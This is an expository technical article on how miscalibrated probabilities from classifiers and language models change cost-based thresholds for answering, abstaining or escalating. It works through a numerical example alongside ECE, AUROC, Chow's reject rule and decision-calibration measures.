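# How miscalibrated probabilities change decisions to answer, abstain, retrieve or escalate

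## How predicted probabilities become decisions

Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, and the software around them compares that probability with a threshold before acting. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) opens with a customer-support system that has to choose a team for a ticket from a customer who complains of a double charge and wants a refund today. The system forwards the ticket if the probability of its best choice is high enough. Otherwise, it can abstain (give no answer), retrieve (look up documents and try again), or escalate (pass the case to a person or a stronger model). Many papers write "defer" instead of "escalate". A cascade is a chain of models in which a cheaper model answers first and passes some cases to a more expensive one.

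Decision models, a class of products that spread quickly in autumn 2026, take a question with a fixed list of options and return probabilities instead of text. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) gives classifying an input, routing a request and choosing the next action as typical uses. The model returns no recommendation, so the caller has to decide what to do next. For example, Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked OpenAI's model whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and got back only a probability of 0.0. Hamel Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people leaving the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task.

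A threshold of 0.75 works as intended only if answers with a probability of 0.75 are right about three times in four. The system will act on answers it should have held back if the probabilities are too high, and hold back good answers if they are too low. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because miscalibration changes the probabilities but not the answers. A system can also rank answers badly, often giving wrong answers higher probabilities than right ones. Recalibration uses cases with known answers to fit a function from raw to accurate probabilities. It can correct probabilities that are too high or too low, but it usually can't fix bad ranking.

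### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being correct. For a system that picks from a list, it is the probability of the option it picked. For a yes/no question, the output is usually the probability of "yes", so the 0.0 for the pelicans means the answer is "no", with a confidence of 1.0.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and outcomes: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the system's answer, $Y$ for the right one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, a perfectly calibrated system satisfies

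$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence is above that share and underconfident when it is below. Calibration describes groups of cases and has little to do with how good the answers are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong.

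The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ cases into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases $n_m$ in bin $m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(m) - \mathrm{conf}(m)\bigr|.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end, because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel out. It also ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so an overconfident system and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

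### A running example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a system has a 0.95 probability of correctly answering each of 400 cases, 0.80 for each of another 300, 0.60 for each of another 200 and 0.40 for each of the last 100. The expected number of correct answers is 380 + 240 + 120 + 40 = 780, an accuracy of 78%. If the system's confidence equals these probabilities, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Three miscalibrated versions of the system give the same answers, but one adds 0.10 to every confidence, one adds 0.20 and one subtracts 0.10, with confidence capped at 1.

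| | Correct answers | Calibrated | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cases | 380 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 300 cases | 240 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 200 cases | 120 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100 cases | 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean confidence | | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy | | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

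Because of the ceiling, the top group can rise by only 0.05, so the upward shifts produce an ECE smaller than the shift itself. Adding 0.20, for example, gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14.

Errors of this size occur in practice. The finding that accurate neural networks can be badly calibrated goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper compared image and text classifiers and found an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10 in most of them. A 110-layer network was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.165 on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. An older, less accurate five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy.

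Newer image models can instead be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (an ECE of 0.038). Calibration also varies widely among decision models. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 0.020 for their company's model, GLiDE V1.2, and 0.080 for its competitor Jev 1.14, on a leaderboard whose maintainers do the scoring. Jev's average confidence was 7.3 percentage points above its accuracy, so it is close to the +0.10 column of the table.

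Most large language models have no public calibration measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measurement of calibration. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey. A team that wants to set a probability threshold for one of these models will probably have to measure its calibration itself.

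### Ranking

Ranking is the order in which confidence places the cases, whatever the numerical values. The common measure of it is the AUROC of confidence (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat{p}^{\,+} > \hat{p}^{\,-}),$$

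where $\hat{p}^{\,+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer, $\hat{p}^{\,-}$ that of the wrong one, and a tie counts as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC in papers on detectors is often a different quantity, which compares positive cases with negative ones, such as scans with and without a tumour.

In the running example, the calibrated confidence has an AUROC of 0.78 (which equals the accuracy only by coincidence). Adding or subtracting 0.10 changes neither the order of the groups nor the AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense state this as a general rule for any model that inflates all its confidences equally, but the rule fails once confidences are capped at 1.00. Adding 0.20 puts the two best groups at 1.00, and the AUROC falls to 0.73. A recalibration function can then bring the ECE back to zero by mapping 1.00 to 0.89, the two groups' joint accuracy, but it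 cannot separate the 95% group from the 80% group because both now have the same confidence.

In a more extreme case, all 1,000 cases have a confidence of 0.78. The ECE is zero, but the scores don't rank the cases at all, so the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold lets through either every case or none. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) makes the point more generally, noting that a model that always predicts the average outcome has no calibration error but is not necessarily a good predictor.

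### Coverage and selective risk

The two quantities that describe a threshold at work are coverage, the share of cases in which the system acts on its own answer, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. For a threshold $\tau$ and confidences $\hat{p}_i$,

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{p}_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{p}_i \ge \tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : \hat{p}_i \ge \tau\}}.$$

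With a threshold of 0.75, the calibrated system in the example acts on its two best groups. Its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 80 errors in 700 cases, or 11.4%. Adding 0.20 to the predicted probabilities also lifts the 60% group over the threshold, which raises coverage to 90% and selective risk to 17.8%. Subtracting 0.10 leaves only the best group, with 40% coverage and 5% risk. Adding 0.10 changes no decisions, because no group crosses 0.75, even though the ECE is 0.08. The harm from such shifts depends on how bad errors and missed answers are, and the ECE alone is not enough to determine it.

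GLiDE V1.2, for example, is right in 81.5% of all cases in the leaderboard's sample. With a threshold of 0.8, it acts on 67.9% of them at a selective risk of 5.0%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers coverage to 56.0% and selective risk to 2.6%. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every possible coverage, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, where lower is better. AURC and AUROC both use the probabilities only to order the cases, but AURC, unlike AUROC, also improves when the system makes fewer mistakes.

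### Where confidence comes from

In a classifier, confidence falls out of the computation. The network produces a raw score $z_k$ (a "logit") for each option $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A model's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any option. Decision models such as GLiDE work the same way, but the list of options changes from question to question.

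When a language model writes a free-form answer, it assigns probabilities to tokens, the word fragments that make up its text. Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. Long answers get low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Neither number necessarily equals the probability that the answer is true.

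*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that a model can assign very different token probabilities to the same answer under different prompts. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, Kim and Kang fixed each answer and its label as right or wrong, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The answers were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. This is the same distortion as in the running example, but the average AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change of prompt reordered the answers as well as rescaling their confidence. A team that chooses a threshold under one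 prompt and uses it under another is in effect applying it to a different confidence score.

A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". This works for almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals. It is also the only numerical confidence most users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that for models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities, but it depends on how the request is phrased. In Kim and Kang's experiment it was worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.433 compared with roughly 0.3 for the token probabilities.

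*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines stated confidence with token probabilities. After the model writes "0." to begin stating its confidence, the method averages the values for the ten possible next digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. The digit 7 counts as 0.75, 8 as 0.85 and so on. If a model puts half its probability on 7 and half on 9, the method gives a confidence of 0.85, although the model would print only one of those two digits.

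The remaining source is agreement among repeated samples, or self-consistency. The researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness in the output and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. The method requires several runs per question, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

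*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement with stated confidence, using GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Agreement correlated better with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had the better AURC (0.30 against 0.44, where lower is better). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On 50 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the model stated a usable confidence for only three, averaging 0.92. Neither signal was reliable enough to be the sole basis for abstaining.

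None of these numbers shows why the model is uncertain. A confidence of 0.5 can come from the question, such as when its wording is ambiguous, or from gaps in the model's knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty comes from the question, and retrieval or more training when it comes from gaps in knowledge.

### Imposed and chosen abstention

The thresholds discussed so far are applied outside the model, by a caller who receives an answer with its confidence and decides whether to use it. A model can also decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or choosing an equivalent option. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish the two in their own system. The caller can apply any threshold after the model has answered and change it at will, whereas what the model learned in training determines whether it chooses "I don't know" over the other answers. An application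 can use both, accepting the model's refusals and then withholding any remaining answer with low confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied how a model's confidence relates to its choice to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. When they added a fifth option for abstaining, the model abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its recalibrated confidence from the first round predicted when it abstained better than the difficulty of the question did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The change was gradual, with each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

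To test whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains, the researchers added patterns associated with high or low confidence to the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

Chosen abstention therefore works roughly like a confidence threshold, but the model applies it inconsistently, which adds errors. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but this lowered its error rate only from 36% on all questions to 31% on those it answered. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If its confidence ranked the test questions equally well, an external threshold that kept the same number of answers, 434, would have let through at most 81 of the 363 wrong ones, an error rate of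 no more than 19%. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, which falsely warned the model that some questions had no correct option.

Writing the threshold into the prompt is a compromise between the two arrangements, and how well it works depends heavily on the wording. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained in fewer than 5% of cases until the threshold reached 80%. They had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

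## Setting a threshold from costs, and what a biased probability does to it

Whether a threshold sits in the calling software or in the prompt, someone has to choose its value based on how much worse it is to act wrongly than to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assigns no cost to a correct action and reduces the problem to two costs. The cost of a wrong action, $c_w$, covers the harm and the work of putting it right. The cost of an escalation, $c_\ell$, is the time and effort of the person who takes over.

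### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a system has probability $p$ of being right about a case. If it acts, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_w$. If it escalates, the cost is $c_\ell$ whatever the value of $p$. Acting is at least as cheap as escalating when

$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_\ell.$$

Dividing by $c_w$ and rearranging gives

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w} = \tau^*.$$

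The system should act when its confidence is at least $\tau^*$, provided that the confidence equals $p$. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If sending a support ticket to the wrong team wastes 20 minutes of staff time, and having a person choose the team takes 5 minutes, an error costs as much as four escalations and the threshold is 0.75. It would be 0.90 if an error cost as much as ten escalations and 0.98 if it cost as much as fifty. The default of 0.50, which Husain and Saha saw people leave unchanged, is right for escalation only if an error costs exactly as much as two escalations. When an error costs less than an escalation, the threshold is below zero and the system should always act.

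On a yes/no question, the two possible errors often have different costs. Blocking a genuine payment as fraud is a nuisance, while letting a fraudulent one through can be expensive. According to Allahyar and colleagues, a system that has to answer should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is at least $C_{\mathrm{FP}}/(C_{\mathrm{FP}}+C_{\mathrm{FN}})$, where $C_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the cost of a false "yes" and $C_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the cost of a false "no".

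When the system can also escalate, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. If a blocked genuine payment costs 4, a missed fraud 20 and an escalation 1, the system should answer "fraud" when the probability of fraud is at least 0.75, answer "genuine" when it is at most 0.05, and escalate everything in between. An answer of "fraud" with 90% confidence therefore goes through, but an answer of "genuine" with 90% confidence goes to a person, because a 10% chance of missing a fraud has an expected cost of 2, twice the cost of escalating.

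### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow derived this rule in two papers, both reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977). The first, from 1957, is about machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Because printing wears and devices are noisy, Chow let the machine reject a character it could not read reliably, and gave separate weights to correct readings, rejections and errors.

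The second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), puts the rule in the form that most later work uses. With costs $W_c$ for a correct reading, $W_r$ for a rejection and $W_e$ for an error, the machine rejects a character when its highest probability is below $1-t$, where

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

Setting $W_c = 0$ gives the threshold above. Keeping $W_c$ in the formula helps when a correct action has its own value. If that value equals the cost of an escalation ($W_c=-1$, $W_r=1$, $W_e=4$), the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.60.

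Chow also proved that, among all rules with the same error rate, this one rejects the fewest cases, so it is useful even to someone who cannot quantify the harm of an error. Every case that passes the threshold has at most a probability $t$ of being wrong, so the selective risk cannot exceed $t$. The error rate can also be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking the answers. This amounts to adding up $1-\hat{p}$ over the accepted cases. It would save a great deal of labelling, but it works only if the probabilities are right.

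The simple formula makes several assumptions, most importantly that whoever receives an escalated case resolves it correctly. If the reviewer makes mistakes, the real cost of escalating is higher, which lowers the threshold. A model can also still answer wrongly after retrieving documents.

The formula also applies one pair of costs to every case. Chow pointed out in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine, and he allowed a different weight for each confusion. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of rejection, and therefore the threshold, varies from case to case. If a complicated dispute takes a reviewer three times as long as an ordinary ticket and an error costs the same in both, the threshold for the dispute is 0.25 instead of 0.75. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that fixing both costs is a simplification, since in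 practice they may be uncertain or depend on context.

The remaining assumption is that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave a better trade-off on remote-sensing images.

### What a constant bias does

Suppose the system reports a confidence of $p + m$, with the same bias $m$ in every case. A positive $m$ means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. A caller who applies $\tau^*$ to the reported confidence acts when $p + m \ge \tau^*$, or equivalently when

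$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w} - m.$$

Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and underconfidence raises it by the size of the bias. With a nominal threshold of 0.75, overconfidence of 0.20 lets the system act on cases it has only a 55% chance of getting right. Underconfidence of 0.10 makes it escalate every case where that chance is below 85%.

A biased probability therefore has the same effect as a mistake about costs. A threshold of 0.55 would be right if an error cost 2.2 escalations instead of 4, and a threshold of 0.85 would be right if it cost 6.7. Small biases distort the decision most when an error costs far more than an escalation. If an error costs 50 escalations, the threshold is 0.98, and overconfidence of 0.02 has the same effect as assuming that an error costs 25 escalations.

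DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. At an effective threshold $\tau$, the expected cost per case is

$$C(\tau) = c_\ell\,F(\tau) + c_w \int_{\tau}^{1} (1-p)\,f(p)\,dp,$$

where $f(p)$ is the density of cases with a probability $p$ of being right, and $F(\tau)$ is the share of cases in which that probability is below $\tau$. The first term is the cost of escalations and the second is the cost of errors. The derivative is

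$$C'(\tau) = f(\tau)\,\bigl[c_\ell - (1-\tau)\,c_w\bigr] = c_w\, f(\tau)\,(\tau - \tau^*).$$

The derivative of the cost is never positive below $\tau^*$ and never negative above it, so moving the effective threshold away from $\tau^*$ in either direction never lowers the cost and can raise it. The derivative contains $f(\tau)$, which is zero where there are no cases, so a bias doesn't change the cost if no cases lie between the correct threshold and the effective one. The theorem compares only biases in the same direction. Overconfidence of 0.10 and underconfidence of 0.10 can have quite different costs, depending on how many cases lie on each side of the threshold.

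When cases are spread evenly around the threshold, integrating the derivative gives an extra cost per case of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c_w\, f(\tau^*)\, m^2.$$

Doubling the bias quadruples the cost, because more cases cross the threshold and the additional mistakes are worse. With $c_w = 4$, $c_\ell = 1$ and cases spread evenly from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.10 costs 20 per 1,000 cases and a bias of 0.20 costs 80.

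Real biases are seldom constant. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, the same model could be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. The argument still applies if confidence ranks the cases correctly. The bias near the threshold then matters most, because an error of 0.10 in a case that is almost certainly right rarely changes what the system does.

### The running example with costs

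In the running example, suppose an error costs 4 and an escalation costs 1, which makes the threshold 0.75. The expected cost of acting on a case is 0.20 in the 95% group, 0.80 in the 80% group, 1.60 in the 60% group and 2.40 in the 40% group. Since escalating costs 1, the best policy is to act on the first two groups and escalate the other two.

| | Calibrated | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
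| Effective threshold | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Cases escalated | 300 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong actions | 80 | 80 | 160 | 20 |
| Wrong actions implied by the confidence | 80 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Selective risk | 11.4% | 11.4% | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Cost of errors | 320 | 320 | 640 | 80 |
| Cost of escalations | 300 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Total cost | 620 | 620 | 740 | 680 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

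Adding 0.20 makes the system act on the 60% group. Each of those 200 cases costs 0.60 more than an escalation would, which accounts for the extra 120. Subtracting 0.10 makes the system escalate the 80% group, which adds 0.20 for each of 300 cases, or 60 in total. Adding 0.10 lowers the effective threshold from 0.75 to 0.65, but no decisions change because no cases fall between those values.

The overconfident version is hard to detect from its own output. Its confidence implies 40 wrong actions when there are 160, so an operator who used Chow's method of estimating errors without labels would underestimate them by a factor of four. Labelled cases may not reveal the problem either. The selective risk is 17.8%, below the 25% that the costs seem to allow, because it averages the 40% error rate in the group that should have gone to a person with the lower rates in the two better groups.

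The total also combines costs that may fall on different people. Overconfidence harms the people affected by wrong actions, such as customers whose tickets go to the wrong team. Underconfidence burdens reviewers and whoever pays them, and makes customers wait for answers the system already had right. Adding 0.20 cuts reviewing costs from 300 to 100 but doubles the cost of errors. A department that pays for reviews and never hears about the errors would mistake this for a saving. Subtracting 0.10 gives reviewers 300 more cases and prevents 60 errors, which is five reviews for each error prevented, when preventing an error is worth only four reviews.

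Anyone who knows the bias can cancel it by moving the threshold. When 0.20 has been added to the probabilities, raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the total cost back to 620. This fails when the best policy treats two groups differently but the ceiling on confidence has given them the same score. If an error costs 10, for example, the best policy is to act only on the 95% group, for a total cost of 800. Adding 0.20 puts both the 95% and 80% groups at the ceiling, so no threshold can separate them. Acting on both would cost 1,100, so the lowest-cost option left is to escalate all 1,000 cases, for a total cost of 1,000.

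An error in a probability changes the cost only if it moves a case across the threshold. In the example, a constant bias anywhere from −0.05 to just under +0.15 leaves the cost unchanged. Adding 0.14 gives a larger ECE than subtracting 0.06 (0.104 versus 0.06), but only the subtraction raises the cost, by 60. A system that reported 1.00 for the two better groups and 0 for the other two would have an ECE of 0.24, worse than any version in the table, yet it would make the best possible decisions at this threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) builds on the same observation. With a threshold of 0.80, it doesn't matter whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, so a classifier can learn which side of the threshold a case belongs on without estimating its probability.

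However, such a classifier is suited to only one set of costs. The version with 0.10 added is harmless at a threshold of 0.75, but a user whose errors cost 8 has a threshold of 0.875. The bias raises the 80% group above that threshold, which increases the total cost from 760 to 940. A provider that sells probabilities to many customers cannot know all their thresholds, so it needs a measure of calibration that covers more than one.

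### Calibration measures based on decisions

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define such a measure, the calibration decision loss (CDL). They start with a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, when it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their decisions.

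For one decision task, the loss from miscalibration is how much the average payoff would improve if the user replaced each probability with the actual frequency of the outcome among cases given that probability. In the running example, this loss is 0.12 per case when 0.20 is added to the probabilities, 0.06 when 0.10 is subtracted, and zero when 0.10 is added. The CDL is the largest such loss over all possible tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions. For users with larger payoffs, the maximum loss grows in proportion. If the CDL is low, nobody who takes the probabilities at face value would gain much by recalibrating them first.

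Hu and Wu prove that ECE limits this quantity from both sides:

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \le \mathrm{CDL} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

An ECE of 0.10 is thus compatible with a CDL from 0.01 to 0.20. The upper limit is safe but loose. For the version with 0.10 subtracted and errors that cost 4, it allows a loss of up to 800 per 1,000 cases, but the actual loss is 60. A team that knows its costs will learn more by calculating the loss at its own threshold.

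The CDL is also hard to measure. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated predictor whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each probability occurs only once in a finite sample, so with hindsight a user could replace each one with the outcome that followed. The sample's CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero.

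Bairaktari and colleagues' solution is for users to round each probability down to one of a few levels and act on the rounded value, so that each level contains many cases. A user's loss from swapping actions is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded probabilities, and this ECE can be estimated from a sample. The best number of levels grows with the cube root of the sample size and is about ten for 1,000 cases. They also propose a softened version of the CDL that needs fewer cases for the same precision.

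Decision calibration, introduced in 2021, offers a guarantee to a chosen group of users instead of everyone. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) summarizes it as requiring that these users be unable to tell the predicted distribution of outcomes from the true one. In particular, the total cost a user calculates from the probabilities for their own decisions should match the real total. The version with 0.20 added fails this test because its confidence implies an error cost of 160, while the real cost is 640.

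*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that users who act on decision-calibrated probabilities have no swap regret, meaning they could not have done better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. They also have no type regret, meaning they would not have done better by following the rule meant for a user with different costs. When decision calibration is only approximate, the possible regret grows with the number of actions.

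The running example shows why the second guarantee is useful. With 0.20 added, the system has no swap regret at a threshold of 0.75, because escalating all 900 cases it acted on would cost more, and so would acting on the 100 it escalated. But the user could lower the total cost from 740 to 620 by using the 0.95 threshold meant for someone whose errors cost 20. That difference of 120 is type regret. A weaker condition, U-calibration, guarantees only that trusting the probabilities is no worse than taking the same action every time. All four versions meet this condition for this task, since always acting costs 880 and always escalating costs 1,000.

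None of these measures penalizes poor ranking. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes that the CDL compares a predictor with the calibrated version of itself. The system that reports 0.78 for every case therefore has a CDL of zero. At a threshold of 0.75, however, it costs 880, more than any of the biased versions in the table.

Net benefit, a standard measure in clinical prediction, does take ranking into account. A doctor who would treat patients from a 10% risk of disease upwards implicitly accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine the two outcomes. For a treatment threshold $p_t$ and $N$ patients,

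$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. In the running example, correct actions count as true positives and wrong actions as false positives. At a threshold of 0.75, each wrong action cancels three correct ones. The calibrated version has 620 correct actions and 80 wrong ones, for a net benefit of 0.38. Adding 0.10 to its probabilities leaves the net benefit at 0.38, adding 0.20 lowers it to 0.26, and subtracting 0.10 lowers it to 0.32. The system that always reports 0.78 has a net benefit of 0.12.

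These figures are the total costs in another form. Escalating everything has a total cost of 1,000, and each 0.01 of net benefit lowers that by 10. For a user with that threshold, the system with the higher net benefit has the lower total cost, whether its advantage comes from better calibration, better ranking or more correct answers. This is guaranteed only at that threshold and for cases like those in the evaluation, so clinical researchers usually plot net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors and patients might reasonably choose.

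## Finding out whether the scale or the ranking is wrong

Total cost and net benefit measure how well a system decides at a given threshold, but they don't distinguish bad results caused by the scale of its probabilities from those caused by their ranking. Comparing measures that depend on the scale with measures that depend only on the ranking can separate the two causes.

### Why a change of scale preserves the risk-coverage curve

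Suppose a system reports $\phi(\hat{p})$ instead of $\hat{p}$, where $\phi$ is a strictly increasing function. For any old threshold $\tau$,

$$\phi(\hat{p}_i) \ge \phi(\tau) \iff \hat{p}_i \ge \tau,$$

so the threshold $\phi(\tau)$ accepts exactly the cases that $\tau$ accepted before. Coverage and selective risk are the same at each pair of equivalent thresholds, which leaves the risk-coverage curve, and with it the AURC, unchanged. The AUROC of confidence stays the same too, because it depends only on order.

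When miscalibration shifts the probabilities, a fixed numerical threshold can select the wrong number of cases. Two of the biased versions in the running example therefore escalated 100 and 600 cases instead of 300. A quota such as "review the 300 least confident" avoids this problem. In all four versions, the 300 least confident cases are the 60% and 40% groups, so every version makes 80 errors and costs 620.

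The quota fails only where capping confidence at 1.00 has left cases tied that were previously ranked. If reviewers can take 600 cases, the calibrated system acts on only the 400 cases in the 95% group and makes 20 errors. Adding 0.20 to the confidence scores ties 700 cases at 1.00, so the system has to choose 400 of them arbitrarily and makes about 46 errors.

A quota also fixes the workload and lets the risk vary. If next week's tickets are harder, the system will still act on 70% of them. A team with a fixed number of reviewers can therefore work with miscalibrated confidence, but a team that must weigh the harm from an error against the effort of an escalation needs probabilities on the right scale.

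### Perfect calibration with no ranking

Good calibration does not imply good ranking either. The system that reports 0.78 for every case is one example. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a clearer one, with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

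Model A gives all its predictions the same confidence, and has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Model B gives its correct predictions a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4, so it has an ECE of 0.40 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who ignores B's predictions below 0.5 never acts on a wrong one. Recalibration would change B's 0.6 to 1 and its 0.4 to 0, but it can't separate A's correct predictions from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

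However, Model B is the better choice only if an error is worse than twelve escalations. In 1,000 cases, acting on all of A's predictions produces 50 errors, while B leaves 600 cases for someone else to decide. A also has the better AURC (0.05 against 0.23) because it makes fewer mistakes.

### When recalibration changes the order

The proof requires a single strictly increasing function of the confidence itself. Several common recalibration methods do not meet this condition.

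Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number $T$. If the chosen answer's logit exceeds that of option $j$ by $d_j$, the confidence becomes

$$\hat{p}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the sum covers the options the model did not choose. With two options the sum has one term, so a larger lead means higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more options, the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a case with logits (−2, −3, −3) and a case with logits (0, −0.1, −3). At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428.

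In the first case the answer leads both rivals by 1. In the second it barely leads one rival and is far ahead of the other. A very low temperature ranks cases by the lead over the runner-up, and a very high one by the average lead over all the other options. Once the temperature passes the crossing point (about 1.72 here), the order stays reversed. Rabanser and Papernot therefore can't conclude that swaps are rare from the fact that two confidences coincide only at isolated temperatures. Every pair with a crossing point between 1 and the fitted temperature changes places, and the number of such pairs has to be measured.

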